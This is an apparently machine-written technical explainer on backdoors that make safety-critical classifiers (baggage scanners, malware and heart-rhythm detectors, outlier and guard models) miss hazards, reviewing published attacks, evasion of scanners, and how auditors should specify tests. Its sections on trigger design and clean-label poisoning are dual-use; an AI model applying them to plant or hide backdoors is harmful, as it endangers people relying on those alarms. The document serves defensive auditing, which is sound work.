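# Backdoors That Silence Alarms in Safety-Critical Classifiers

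## What an alarm-suppressing backdoor is

Many machine-learning models are built to raise an alarm. They look for weapons in X-rays of luggage, harmful program files, dangerous rhythms in heart traces, or pedestrians on the road ahead of a car. An alarm classifier is a model whose output decides whether a warning goes out, and a hazard is an input that should trigger the warning. Alarm classifiers include object detectors, which draw labeled boxes around the things they find in a picture, if some of those things are dangerous. A detector is silent when it draws no box around a dangerous object.

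A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone builds into a safety-critical classifier, usually through its training, and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In an alarm-suppressing backdoor, the trigger makes the model miss a hazard. Without the trigger, the model performs about as well as one with no backdoor, which makes the backdoor hard to find.

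### Thresholds and the four outcomes

Most classifiers compute a score for each input, say between 0 and 1, rather than a plain yes or no. The operator sets a threshold, and the alarm sounds when the score reaches it. There are then four possible outcomes.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | Hit | Miss |
| No hazard | False alarm | Correct silence |

Recall is the share of hazards that raise the alarm, hits / (hits + misses), and the miss rate is the share that do not. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that raise the alarm, false alarms / (false alarms + correct silences), not the share of alarms that are false. An operator who lowers the threshold catches more hazards but also stops more harmless bags.

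A miss is an omission and a false alarm is a commission, terms that come from research on people who work with automated aids. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the standard definition, in which people commit an omission error when they overlook a problem because the aid failed to detect it, and a commission error when they follow the aid's wrong advice. The model's failure is separate from the human one but tends to lead to it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated hospital system, with one dangerous prescription hidden in every scenario. The students missed it 49% of the time without alert software and 8% of the time with working software. When the software failed to flag the dangerous prescription and flagged a safe drug instead, they missed it 78% of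 the time, more often than with no software at all, although they knew that alerts were occasionally wrong and had instructions to check a drug reference. The false alert may have drawn some attention away from the real error, so silence alone may not explain the whole difference.

### How a backdoor works

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) credits the first backdoor poisoning attack to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Gu and colleagues began with a thought experiment in which two neural networks run side by side. One classifies the picture, the other detects only the trigger, and a final stage lets the second override the first. A buyer who had specified the design would notice the extra network. Gu and colleagues showed that one network of the ordinary design can learn both tasks. They added pictures with the trigger and a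 false label to the training data, and the network learned to link the two as it would any other pattern.

Their main demonstration used a detector for American traffic signs. With three different stickers as triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note, the backdoored detectors read between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The team then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Changing the detection threshold would be unlikely to correct an error made with such high confidence. On clean images, the backdoored detectors' average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor. But in the detector triggered by a picture of a bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a buyer who checked each class separately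 would have had reason to be suspicious, though not proof of a backdoor.

Gu and colleagues describe an attacker with two aims. The backdoored model must reach the accuracy the buyer requires on the buyer's held-out data, which the attacker has never seen. Its output must also differ from an honestly trained model's on inputs that carry the trigger.

The simplest trigger is a fixed patch. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, write the stamping of a patch onto a picture x as

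x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here δ is the pattern, m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The original picture stays where m is 0, and the pattern replaces it where m is 1. Other triggers, such as a colour filter over the whole image, a phrase in a text or a run of bytes in a file, fit this form less neatly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that trained more than 19,000 models, about half of them with trojans, to test how well detection methods work. Its collection includes conditional triggers, such as ones that act only in one part of the picture or only in one colour.

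A trigger of any form has to be rare in normal operation. Otherwise, as NIST points out, it would disrupt the model's everyday work and make users suspicious. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), from IARPA, the agency that ran TrojAI, gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians but treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian. If the model is meant to warn of soldiers, this error is a missed alarm. Such a patch can also appear without an attacker's involvement, so a rare trigger may still occur in normal use.

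Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works: the model's accuracy on clean inputs, and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works as intended. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) measured both in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, using everyday objects as triggers for face-recognition models. With a quarter of the training data poisoned, six of the seven objects, including sunglasses and a bandana, had attack success rates of at least 98% on one network. The rate for clip-on earrings was only 69%, because the network relied little on the edges of the face. For an alarm-suppressing backdoor, the attack success rate is the share of triggered hazards that raise no alarm. This rate has to be compared with the model's ordinary miss rate, because a model that misses 5% of all hazards would miss roughly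 5% of triggered ones even without a backdoor.

### Triggers that work only on hazards

Some backdoors respond to the trigger on any input, while source-conditional backdoors respond only on inputs of certain classes. *BadPatches* (2025) calls the two types source-agnostic and source-specific. In the source-conditional training method that *CASSOCK* (2022) describes, the training data contain mislabelled examples from the chosen class and "cover samples" from other classes, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the trigger alone is not enough to change the answer. In an experiment in *STRIP* (2019), such a trigger succeeded on 98.2% of pictures from the chosen classes, but also on 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. *Demon in the Variant* (2019) notes that some older detection methods assume the trigger overrides everything else in the input, which is not true of source-conditional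 backdoors.

The distinction is largely invisible in the decisions of a model with only two outputs, alarm and silence. The model should stay silent on a harmless bag whether or not the bag carries a silencing trigger, so every alarm-suppressing backdoor looks source-conditional, however its maker built it. An auditor who tests suspected triggers on harmless inputs and records only whether the alarm sounds will learn nothing. The tests have to use hazards, or at least record the score. The distinction matters again when a detector separates several kinds of hazard, because a trigger may hide guns and leave knives visible.

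### Silence or false alarms from the same technique

The same technique can create a backdoor that suppresses alarms or one that causes false alarms, depending only on which training examples the attacker alters and how they are relabelled. In a training set with two labels, "hazard" and "harmless", an attacker creates an alarm-suppressing backdoor by adding the trigger to hazard examples and relabelling them "harmless". Doing the reverse, adding the trigger to harmless examples and relabelling them "hazard", creates a false-alarm backdoor.

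Experiments support this. Gu and colleagues also tested all 90 ways of making a classifier mistake one handwritten digit for another, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images for any pair. Tao and colleagues show two models that classify film reviews, one with a planted phrase that makes it label positive reviews negative and one with a phrase that does the reverse. In software meant to flag complaints, the second phrase would stop them from being flagged.

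Clean-label poisoning, in which every altered example keeps its correct label, works the same way without flipping any labels. For TrojAI's botnet traffic detectors, the testers added the trigger to harmless traffic and left the labels unchanged, so the models learned to treat the trigger as a sign that traffic was harmless. The choice between silencing an alarm and raising a false one is clearest in object detectors, where a trigger can delete a bounding box or add a spurious one. *BadDet+* (2026) lists the object disappearance attack, which deletes boxes, as one of the two most prominent backdoor threats to object detectors.

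A suppressed alarm is harder to notice than a false one because nobody is prompted to open the bag. After a false alarm, someone opens the bag and finds nothing, and enough of these will start an inquiry.

### Misses with other causes

Every classifier misses some hazards even without a backdoor, such as a knife that lies edge-on to the X-ray beam or is covered by a laptop. These ordinary misses happen because the hazard is hard to see in the image. A backdoor makes the model miss hazards when the trigger is present, including ones it catches easily when the trigger is removed. Testers who already suspect the right trigger can tell the two kinds of miss apart by comparing the model's output on the same hazard with and without it. This is much harder when they don't know what trigger to test. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a problem throughout TrojAI, because the "trojans"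 that detection methods found were often ordinary classification errors.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make an already trained model err. The attacker needs no part in the training, but has to find a change that happens to fool that particular model. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the pattern first and the model learns to respond to it, so the pattern can be something inconspicuous. The distinction isn't always clear, because researchers have also found single fixed alterations that fool a model on many different inputs, and these behave much like triggers. TrojAI's testers trained their models to resist adversarial examples partly to keep them distinct from backdoors.

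A natural trojan goes further still, since it acts like a backdoor although nobody planted it. Tao and colleagues searched 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315. In one widely used image network, a patch that covered 0.9% of the picture sent 93.8% of 50,000 test images to the same wrong class. In a model that judges film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" could flip 90% of the test samples. They put the cause mainly in the composition of the training data. For the operator the danger is the same as from a planted trigger, because anyone who discovers the pattern can use it. For the auditor it changes what a finding proves: a working trigger shows that the model is vulnerable, and by itself says nothing about sabotage. (Natural trojans also confuse the tools that scan for planted ones.)

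An attacker can also defeat an alarm by making it sound too often. NIST describes an early attack on spam filters in which attackers sent spam full of words from legitimate mail, so that the filter began to block legitimate mail. Gu and colleagues mention "allergy attacks", which led an intrusion detector to treat harmless network traffic as hostile. People who tire of such a system ignore it or switch it off, and then real hazards get through. The outcome resembles a suppressed alarm, but the model may have correctly given a warning that people ignored. The attack is also conspicuous. Poisoning that degrades a model across the board usually shows up in its standard performance figures, according to NIST, while an alarm-suppressing backdoor leaves those figures nearly unchanged.

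### Who could plant one

NIST classifies attackers by what they control: the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs to the deployed model, or only the ability to send queries. Backdoor attacks are unusual because they require action at two stages. Someone must plant the backdoor before or during training, and the same person or someone else must later present the trigger.

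| Party | Controls | Usually does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Some training examples, often their labels | The training procedure and the finished model |
| Model vendor or hired trainer | Data, labels, code, settings and parameters | The buyer's private test data |
| Insider | Whatever the job gives access to | Whatever colleagues guard separately |
| Publisher of a downloadable model | The parameters, often the accompanying code | The buyer's later retraining and test data |

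The data supplier is the least powerful attacker but may still be able to plant a backdoor. Wenger and colleagues assumed an attacker who could only add mislabelled photographs, although their attacks needed 15% to 25% of the training data, a share that few suppliers could corrupt unnoticed. The supplier doesn't need a contract. NIST explains that anyone can submit files to the platforms that provide training examples for malware classifiers, and that the submitter has to rely on clean-label poisoning because anti-virus software labels the files.

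A vendor can change anything in the training as long as the resulting model passes the buyer's acceptance test. Gu and colleagues took this as their main scenario and a downloaded model as their second. Buyers often retrain a downloaded model for a new purpose, which can weaken the backdoor without removing it. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored American sign network on clean Swedish signs, the new network reached 74.9% accuracy on clean pictures but only 61.6% on pictures with the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker can easily circulate such a model by taking a popular one from a public repository, adding the backdoor, and uploading it again under a similar name.

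Insiders don't need such an indirect route because they already have legitimate access. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, sabotaged model training there, though few details are public and nothing points to a hidden trigger. As of January 2026, they knew of no hidden triggers in the wild. This is a reason not to overstate the threat, but it offers limited reassurance because a working backdoor leaves little to notice.

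### The baggage scanner

In a hypothetical example, an airport buys an X-ray baggage detector from an outside vendor. The detector either raises an alarm or stays silent, and it contains an alarm-suppressing backdoor.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Bags in the acceptance test | 10,000 |
| Test bags with a prohibited item | 500 |
| Recall in the test | 95% |
| False-alarm rate in the test | 2% |
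| Bags per year in service | 1,000,000 |
| Bags per year with a prohibited item | 100 |
| Bags that carry the trigger innocently | 1 in 100,000 |
| Attack success rate | 98% |

The trigger might be an unusual arrangement of metal buckles. It occasionally appears by chance on a traveller's bag, whatever the bag contains. A smuggler who knows about the trigger can add it on purpose, and then a prohibited item in the bag raises no alarm 98 times in 100. The airport can measure the first four quantities and count the bags that pass through. It can only estimate how many bags hold a prohibited item, because nobody records the ones that are missed, and it doesn't know that the quantities in the last two rows exist.

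## Documented cases and what an audit should look for

Researchers have built backdoors into detectors of objects, malware, abnormal heartbeats and unusual inputs, and their results show what the airport's auditor might face. These were all laboratory demonstrations, and no case was known outside the lab as of January 2026, so the success rates are evidence of what a backdoor can do, not of how common backdoors are.

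### Object detectors

An object detector finds and names objects, and a backdoor can interfere with both tasks. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) described four kinds of attack, and later papers such as *ODPure* (2026) follow much the same scheme. Chan and colleagues tested the attacks on two detectors and two collections of everyday photographs. The trigger was a small square with a chessboard pattern, and "person" was the class that the attacks added, substituted or removed.

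| Attack | Effect of the trigger | Effect on an alarm | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | A box appears where there is no object | False alarm, if the box has a hazard label | 95–98% |
| Regional misclassification | The object next to the trigger gets a wrong label | Silence, if a hazard gets a harmless label | 59–88% |
| Global misclassification | Every object in the picture gets a wrong label | The same, across the whole picture | 47–76% |
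| Object disappearance | The object next to the trigger gets no box | Silence | 55–80% |

The most direct way to suppress an alarm is to make the detector miss the object, but making it mislabel the object as something harmless also works. If the trigger makes a baggage detector label a gun as an umbrella, nobody opens the bag, but a gun labeled as a knife still sets off the alarm.

Making a person vanish worked less often than making one appear. Chan and colleagues explain that for a false object the detector only has to memorise the trigger, whereas for a disappearance the trigger has to cancel the features of a real object. When it did work, the detectors' average confidence in the vanished people was below 0.22, compared with more than 0.75 without the trigger, and over 80% of the vanished people scored below 0.15. An operator who lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 would therefore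 recover few of them. On detectors without a backdoor, the trigger square removed fewer than 5% of the boxes, so the people did not vanish simply because the square covered them.

After the detectors were retrained on clean photographs from a different collection, the disappearance attack still worked on 63.0% of people with one detector and 50.9% with the other, while the misclassification attacks succeeded only 14% to 18% of the time. Retraining a downloaded detector is therefore weak protection against disappearance, the attack that matters most for an alarm.

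### How a marked object becomes background

Every detector has to decide which parts of a picture contain an object and which are background. Detectors of the widely used YOLO family divide the picture into a grid and compute a confidence score for each candidate box:

C = P(object) × IoU

P(object) is the probability that the cell contains an object. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area the candidate box shares with the true box, divided by the area the two boxes cover together. In a cell that contains only background, P(object) is 0, so training pushes the confidence there towards 0. The detector reports a box only if its confidence is high enough.

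Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, showed that a backdoor can exploit this step. If a pattern occurs only on background in the training pictures, the detector learns to treat it as a sign of background. When the pattern later appears on a pedestrian, the confidence drops and no box appears. Two-stage detectors have a similar weakness, because the first stage picks out regions that may contain an object and does not pass the marked region to the second. All the training labels stay correct, so comparing the pictures with their labels will not reveal the attack. The trigger also hides objects of any class, because the detector has learned to associate it with background.

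The trigger hid 93.5% of marked objects from one YOLO version, 85.9% from a later one, 77.0% from Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, and 50.7% from DETR, a transformer-based detector. Cheng and colleagues counted only objects that the same model had detected without the trigger, and the trigger was at most a fifth of the object's width and height. On detectors without a backdoor, it hid between 1.6% and 6.6%. On clean pictures, mean average precision (mAP) fell by less than one point on all four detectors. mAP, the usual score for detectors, combines the share of real objects that a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct, and averages the result over all classes.

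One detector in the study learned both a trigger that hid objects, which worked 92.0% of the time, and a trigger that made it report objects that weren't there, which worked 98.7% of the time. An auditor who has found a backdoor that causes false alarms should therefore also check for one that suppresses real alarms.

### How far to trust the success rates

*BadDet+* treats disappearance as a special case of misclassification. Most detectors can output "background", either explicitly or in effect, so when an object vanishes, the detector has misclassified it as background. The paper also gives reasons to doubt some of the earlier success rates, and two of those reasons matter a great deal for alarms.

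A detector can draw several boxes around one object. *BadDet+* repeated Chan and colleagues' regional misclassification attack and found that over 99% of the triggered objects received the attacker's label. The attack was almost perfect by this usual measure, but between 45% and 76% of the objects also kept a box with the correct label. An alarm that sounds for any box with a hazard label would still have gone off in those cases.

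Trigger size is the other problem. Cheng and colleagues trained and tested with triggers of a fixed size, but a sticker on a distant car looks smaller than one on a nearby car. In tests where the trigger's size varied with the object's, their attack hid 38% of objects from Faster R-CNN, compared with the 77% they had measured themselves. It hid 32% to 33% from two other detectors.

The team's own attack hid between 97.0% and 98.5% of objects in the stricter test. It requires control of the training process, so a vendor could carry it out but a data supplier could not. mAP on clean images fell by about one point on two detectors and by six on the third, from 50.4 to 44.4. A buyer could notice the six-point drop only by knowing what a model of the same design would score if trained without the backdoor.

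### Everyday objects as triggers

*DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) used an ordinary mug as the trigger instead of a chessboard square, which looks odd to a human observer when it is on a pedestrian. In one version, the mug made every object of a chosen class disappear from the detector's output, and in another it made all objects disappear. The table compares the mug with a conventional patch, both at the testers' usual trigger position and averaged over positions across the whole picture.

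| Trigger and goal | Success at the usual position | Average over all positions |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, one class vanishes | 99.6% | 9.7% |
| Patch, all objects vanish | 96.7% | 16.2% |
| Mug, one class vanishes | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Mug, all objects vanish | 97.7% | 90.6% |

Clean mAP was 72.2 for the detector without a backdoor, and 71.7 and 71.1 for the two versions with the mug. A tester who has the right patch but puts it in the wrong place will see the attack fail about nine times in ten, and may conclude that the model is clean. The team pasted the mug into the pictures digitally, so the mug results do not measure how the attack would perform on camera images of a real room. *BadDet+* notes earlier findings that digital triggers often lose their effect on physical objects, but reports that its own attack carried over to real traffic signs better than previous ones.

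A silencing trigger can be a common object, such as a mug, as long as it is rare among hazards, particularly those in the acceptance test. A baggage detector that reports only weapons gives no alarm on a harmless bag, with or without a mug, so the trigger has no visible effect there. A mug would be too common to be a useful trigger in a detector that labels everything in a kitchen, because people would notice the missing bounding boxes.

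Other triggers need no added object. *CIS-BA* (2025) lists an object turned to a certain angle and a certain combination of objects in one scene, along with near-invisible patterns and a particular T-shirt. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an attack called Detector Collapse, in which a single backdoor makes the detector miss objects, mislabel them and report false ones throughout the scene.

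### Malware classifiers

Many malware classifiers judge a file by measurements called features, such as its size or number of sections. The trigger is then a combination of feature values, which nobody would spot by looking at the file. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) built backdoors that hide any malware with the attacker's chosen combination from the classifier. They tested the attack on classifiers of Windows programs, PDF documents and Android apps. They assumed the attacker could submit harmless files for training but could not choose the labels.

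The best attack on a Windows malware classifier made of decision trees used 8 of its 2,351 features. The classifier then caught fewer than 3% of the triggered malware files, though a clean model had caught all of them. Its accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, and its false-alarm rate rose by less than 0.1 points. A neural network was harder to fool. It still caught about 5% of the malware with a 32-feature trigger, and the attackers needed 128 features to bring that below 1%.

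These figures assume that the attacker can set any feature to any value found in harmless files. Real programs are less flexible, because changing one feature may alter others or stop the program from running. Severi and colleagues wrote a tool that could safely change 17 features in working Windows programs, and then restricted the attacker further.

| What the attacker could do | Triggered malware still caught |
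|---|---|
| Change any feature, with full knowledge of the model | Under 3% |
| Change 17 features, with the ability to query the model | 45% |
| Change 17 features, with no access to the model | 55–57% |
| The same, with a fifth of the training data and a less conspicuous trigger | Roughly 60–89% |

The last range depends on how much data the attacker poisons. The more realistic attacks are much weaker, but a classifier that misses over 40% of a criminal's files has still failed as an alarm.

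Less conspicuous triggers are combinations of feature values that harmless files already share. Hundreds or thousands of harmless files may contain such a combination by chance, so it does not stand out in the training data. The classifier is right to pass these files, so passing them does not reveal the backdoor. Looking for such poisoning is part of checking the training data.

### Hiding one family of malware

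Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe in *Jigsaw Puzzle* that malware authors have little reason to hide anyone's malware but their own. In the paper's attack, the trigger completes a pattern that the malware author's programs already have in common. Neither the trigger nor the shared pattern is supposed to silence the classifier on its own.

The experiments used about 150,000 Android apps, including 14,775 malware apps from 400 families, and protected each of ten families in turn. The backdoor hid between 74% and 98% of the triggered malware from the protected family. It also hid between 9% and 66% of the triggered malware from other families, so it singled out some protected families well and others poorly. On clean apps, the backdoored models' F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, stayed between 0.923 and 0.928, compared with 0.926 for the clean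 model.

A backdoor that protects a small share of malware is hard to find by testing on malware in general. One of the protected families, Leadbolt, had 210 samples in the collection, or about 1.4% of the malware. The backdoor hid 92.7% of triggered Leadbolt files and 8.7% of other triggered malware. Even an auditor who knew the exact trigger could miss the problem. If the auditor added the trigger to a random selection of malware, only about 10% of the files would go undetected, which could look like ordinary classifier error. The auditor would have to report results by family to see the failure on Leadbolt.

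Yang and colleagues also found that a scanner called MNTD could distinguish models with Severi and colleagues' backdoor from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.919, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The scanner did not detect their own backdoor. They attribute this to the combination of a narrow target and correct labels. The effect was slightly weaker when they built the trigger from real program code, which added unintended features. The attack also depends on how much of the training data the attacker has. With a tenth of it, an attacker could still hide 95% of one family, but only 49% of another.

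### Outlier detectors

Some alarms are meant to sound for anything unfamiliar, such as a strange object on the road or a brain scan unlike those of healthy people. A common method is to train a classifier on the familiar classes and raise the alarm when its confidence in all of them is low. *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (Taghavi and Mirzaei, 2024) presents an attack called BATOD that uses two types of trigger. One raises the classifier's confidence in an outlier, so that no alarm sounds. The other lowers its confidence in a normal input and causes a false alarm. Both triggers are faint changes to the whole image.

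With both types in use, the AUROC on street scenes fell from 0.841 for clean inputs to 0.023 for triggered ones. On brain scans, where the outliers were signs of Alzheimer's disease, it fell from 0.953 to 0.019. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen outlier looks more unusual to the model than a randomly chosen normal input, so a value near 0 means that the model ranks the two in the wrong order almost every time. Ordinary backdoors, which make a classifier confuse one familiar class with another, mostly brought the AUROC on street scenes to between 0.44 and 0.60, which is close to guessing.

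Taghavi and Mirzaei also tested each direction separately on street scenes, with conflicting results. In one comparison, the silencing triggers reduced the AUROC to 0.198 and the false-alarm triggers reduced it to 0.084, which suggests that false alarms are easier to cause. In another, the figures were nearly equal, at 0.025 and 0.028. The study shows that both directions work, but not which works better. It also doesn't report the miss rate at a fixed threshold, which an operator would need.

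### Medical, industrial and text alarms

Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, considered a hospital that downloads a model and adapts it to its own patients. The attacker alters the downloaded model without access to the original training data. Their example heartbeat classifier still recognises normal beats and several kinds of abnormal beat. But when the trace contains a short, wave-like segment, the classifier confidently labels other abnormal beats, such as ventricular escape beats, as normal. They also attacked a model for brain scans.

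Wang and colleagues report clean-input accuracy of 98.4% for images and 97.2% for heart traces. They summarise the attack's success on heart traces as an improvement of 27.1% to 56.1% when the hospital has pruned or retrained the model to remove backdoors. Because these figures are improvements rather than success rates, they do not show how many dangerous rhythms would go unreported. The case supports the claim that a heart alarm can have a silencing backdoor, but an auditor can't use it to estimate a miss rate.

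Chip manufacturers worry that a supplier may hide a malicious circuit in a chip. In *Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*, Pan and Mishra put a backdoor into a model that looks for such circuits. The triggers are small changes to a circuit that leave its function the same. Pan and Mishra train a second network to recognise the trigger and then merge it into the first, a method that resembles the thought experiment in *BadNets*. The normal model was 98.5% accurate on 50 benchmark circuits, and the attack reached a success rate of 100%. However, Pan and Mishra counted every wrong answer as a success, including harmless circuits that the model flagged as malicious. They did not separately report the share of malicious circuits that the model missed. For network intrusion, the closest case is TrojAI's botnet traffic detectors.

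Moderation models flag harmful text, and guard models flag it in a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Chan and colleagues list toxic-language and spam detection among the tasks for which researchers had explored backdoors by 2022. The planted phrases in Tao and colleagues' film-review models also work by reversing a model's judgement of a text. But a guard model may have been trained on quite different material and may read much longer texts, so an auditor has to measure its misses directly rather than estimate them from the success rate on film reviews.

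### The specification to write first

An audit that finds nothing rules out only the backdoors that its tests could have revealed. Before testing begins, the specification should therefore state which backdoors the audit is meant to detect.

The specification should first list the hazards, down to the smallest group that someone might want to protect from detection, with the recall for each group at the threshold the operator actually uses. Categories such as "malware" or "weapons" are too coarse, as the Leadbolt example shows. The specification also has to define silence. For a detector, silence means that no box on the hazard has a label that would raise the alarm. This definition includes a gun labelled as an umbrella and excludes the double boxes that inflated the success of the misclassification attacks.

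The auditor next chooses the trigger families, and can limit them to what an attacker could present to the sensor. A coloured sticker hardly shows up in an X-ray image, but a piece of metal does. For a heart monitor, the candidates are short disturbances in the signal; for a malware classifier, they are feature values that a working program can have. The specification should give a range of sizes, angles and positions for each family, because a patch that works in one corner of the image may do nothing in another.

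The auditor then has to decide how much of the scene the trigger might affect. It may hide only the object it touches, or everything in view. Hiding everything is easier to notice in a car whose display normally outlines every vehicle and pedestrian than in a baggage detector that outlines only weapons, because baggage staff see no outlines nearly all day.

A trigger can hide one class of hazard or all of them. Liu and colleagues treat these as different goals, and the difference affects the choice of scanner. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* reports that the scanner ODSCAN fails on attacks that do not turn one particular class into another. Auditors who rely on such a tool should state that they did not cover those attacks.

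Finally, the specification should record what the auditor can access. An auditor who sees only the model's decisions can add suspected triggers to hazards and count the misses. One who also sees the scores can detect a large drop in confidence even when the alarm still sounds. The auditor can run scanners on the model itself if the parameters are available, and can look for poisoned examples if the training data is. Comparing against a clean model of the same design shows whether a trigger hides hazards because of a backdoor or just because it covers them. The access should match the suspected attacker. For example, clean training data from a trusted source would rule out a dishonest data supplier, but not a vendor who interfered with the training.

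For the airport's baggage detector, the specification might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazards | Handguns, knives and explosives, with a separate recall for each |
| Silence | No box with a prohibited-item label on the item, at the airport's threshold |
| Trigger families | Metal shapes, everyday objects, combinations of objects, unusual angles of the item itself |
| Positions | On the item, beside it and elsewhere in the bag, at several sizes and angles |
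| Extent in the picture | The nearest item, and all items in the bag |
| Extent across hazards | Each kind alone, and all kinds together |
| Suspected attacker | The vendor, who controlled the data and the training |
| Access | Scores and parameters, but no training data and no clean model for comparison |
| Not covered | Near-invisible changes to the image file, which a smuggler could not make from outside |

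## What ordinary tests and incident records can show

Besides a specification, an auditor usually has the acceptance test results and the records of the system in use. Both reveal less about suppressed alarms than about false ones. Part of the reason, and the one usually given, is that nobody notices a missing alarm, although for some hazards people soon do.

### Misses that come to light

Unlike a false alarm, which can leave an entry in a log, a miss leaves none. How long the miss stays hidden depends on the hazard. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian may hit them within seconds, and investigators will study the recording. A missed cancer may take years to become apparent. If a passenger carries a knife through security and never uses it, the miss may never be discovered.

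Misses in the Polish cervical screening programme came to light late. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* describes an audit of smears that laboratories had read as normal before the women developed invasive cancer. The auditors identified 613 such cases among about 3.06 million smears from 2010 to 2013. Experts did not review the slides until 2018 to 2021, and they received only 431 of the 613 because laboratories refused or were unable to provide the others. The auditors mixed in 960 other slides so that the experts would not know which ones had preceded a cancer.

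An operator who wants to investigate a missed hazard in the same way needs the original input, the model's score and the exact version of the model. An airport that deletes its X-ray images after a month would not have the input for a miss discovered later than that.

A miss caused by a trigger looks like an ordinary miss, even to someone who has the image. The incident report will record that the detector failed to find a knife, which the airport expects about one time in 20, and the trigger looks like any other object in the bag. The best clue is a missed knife that is in plain view and of a kind the detector normally finds. In that case, the auditor should run the image again with the other objects covered, one at a time, to see whether the detector then finds the knife.

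### Recall figures that leave out the misses

Operators usually investigate only the cases that raise an alarm. In studies of medical tests, this practice causes partial verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if only people with a positive result get the definitive test, the study will find too few misses and overestimate sensitivity, the medical term for recall. At the airport, staff open only the bags that the detector flags, so in a year they would confirm 95 hits and no misses. Their records would show a recall of 100%, even after smugglers began to use the trigger.

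The blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), which doctors use to look for prostate cancer, is a real example. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the diagnostic accuracy of prostate-specific antigen (PSA)* (Merriel, Pocock and colleagues, 2022) combined results from 14,489 patients with symptoms and found that the usual cutoff of 4 ng/ml caught 93% of cancers. But most of the studies it reviewed gave biopsies only to men with a raised PSA or an abnormal examination, so most cancers in other men went uncounted. Merriel and colleagues conclude that the true share of cancers caught is unknown and probably lower.

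*Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* (Ankerst, Chi and colleagues) used data from a trial that recommended a biopsy to every man who had not been diagnosed with cancer after seven years. About 65% of the men analyzed had at least one biopsy, and a PSA cutoff of 4.1 ng/ml caught only 20.5% of the cancers. The gap between 93% and 20.5% does not measure the bias, because the trial admitted only healthy men with a PSA of 3.0 or lower, which excluded many of the cancers that the test would have caught at once. Biopsies can also miss cancers. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* cites a cadaver study in which 12-sample biopsies found only 36% to 53% of prostate cancers.

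A statistician can correct for the bias if somebody has checked at least some of the silent cases. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example of 500 patients who have a scan.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Disease found | Estimated disease in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
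| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. The correction assumes that these patients are typical of everyone with the same scan result. Five cases among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans then imply 50 among all 400 patients with normal scans, and the estimated sensitivity falls to 67 out of 117, or 57%.

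The correction depends heavily on a few patients. If the 40 biopsies had found two cases instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%, rising to 87% with one case and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study of 435 women that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%. An operator who has checked a few silent cases and found no hazards should therefore not report a recall of 100%, with or without the correction.

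### A year at the airport

The baggage example shows how little an accidental trigger would reveal. With 500 hazards in the airport's test and the trigger on one bag in 100,000, the probability that at least one of these hazards carried it is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^500 ≈ 0.5%

If the airport ran 200 such tests, it could expect only one to include a triggered hazard, and that test would be one of about 25 misses.

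A year of normal use reveals little about whether the detector has a backdoor. About 100 bags in that year contain a prohibited item, and the expected number of these that also carry the trigger by accident is 0.001, or one every thousand years. The detector misses about five prohibited items a year for ordinary reasons.

The table compares this with a false-alarm backdoor that has the same trigger and the same success rate.

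| In one year | Silencing backdoor | False-alarm backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Bags on which an accidental trigger matters | 0.001 | 10 |
| Extra errors | About 0.001 misses | About 10 false alarms |
| Ordinary errors of the same kind | 5 misses | 20,000 false alarms |
| Record of each extra error | None, unless the item turns up later | An entry in the log |

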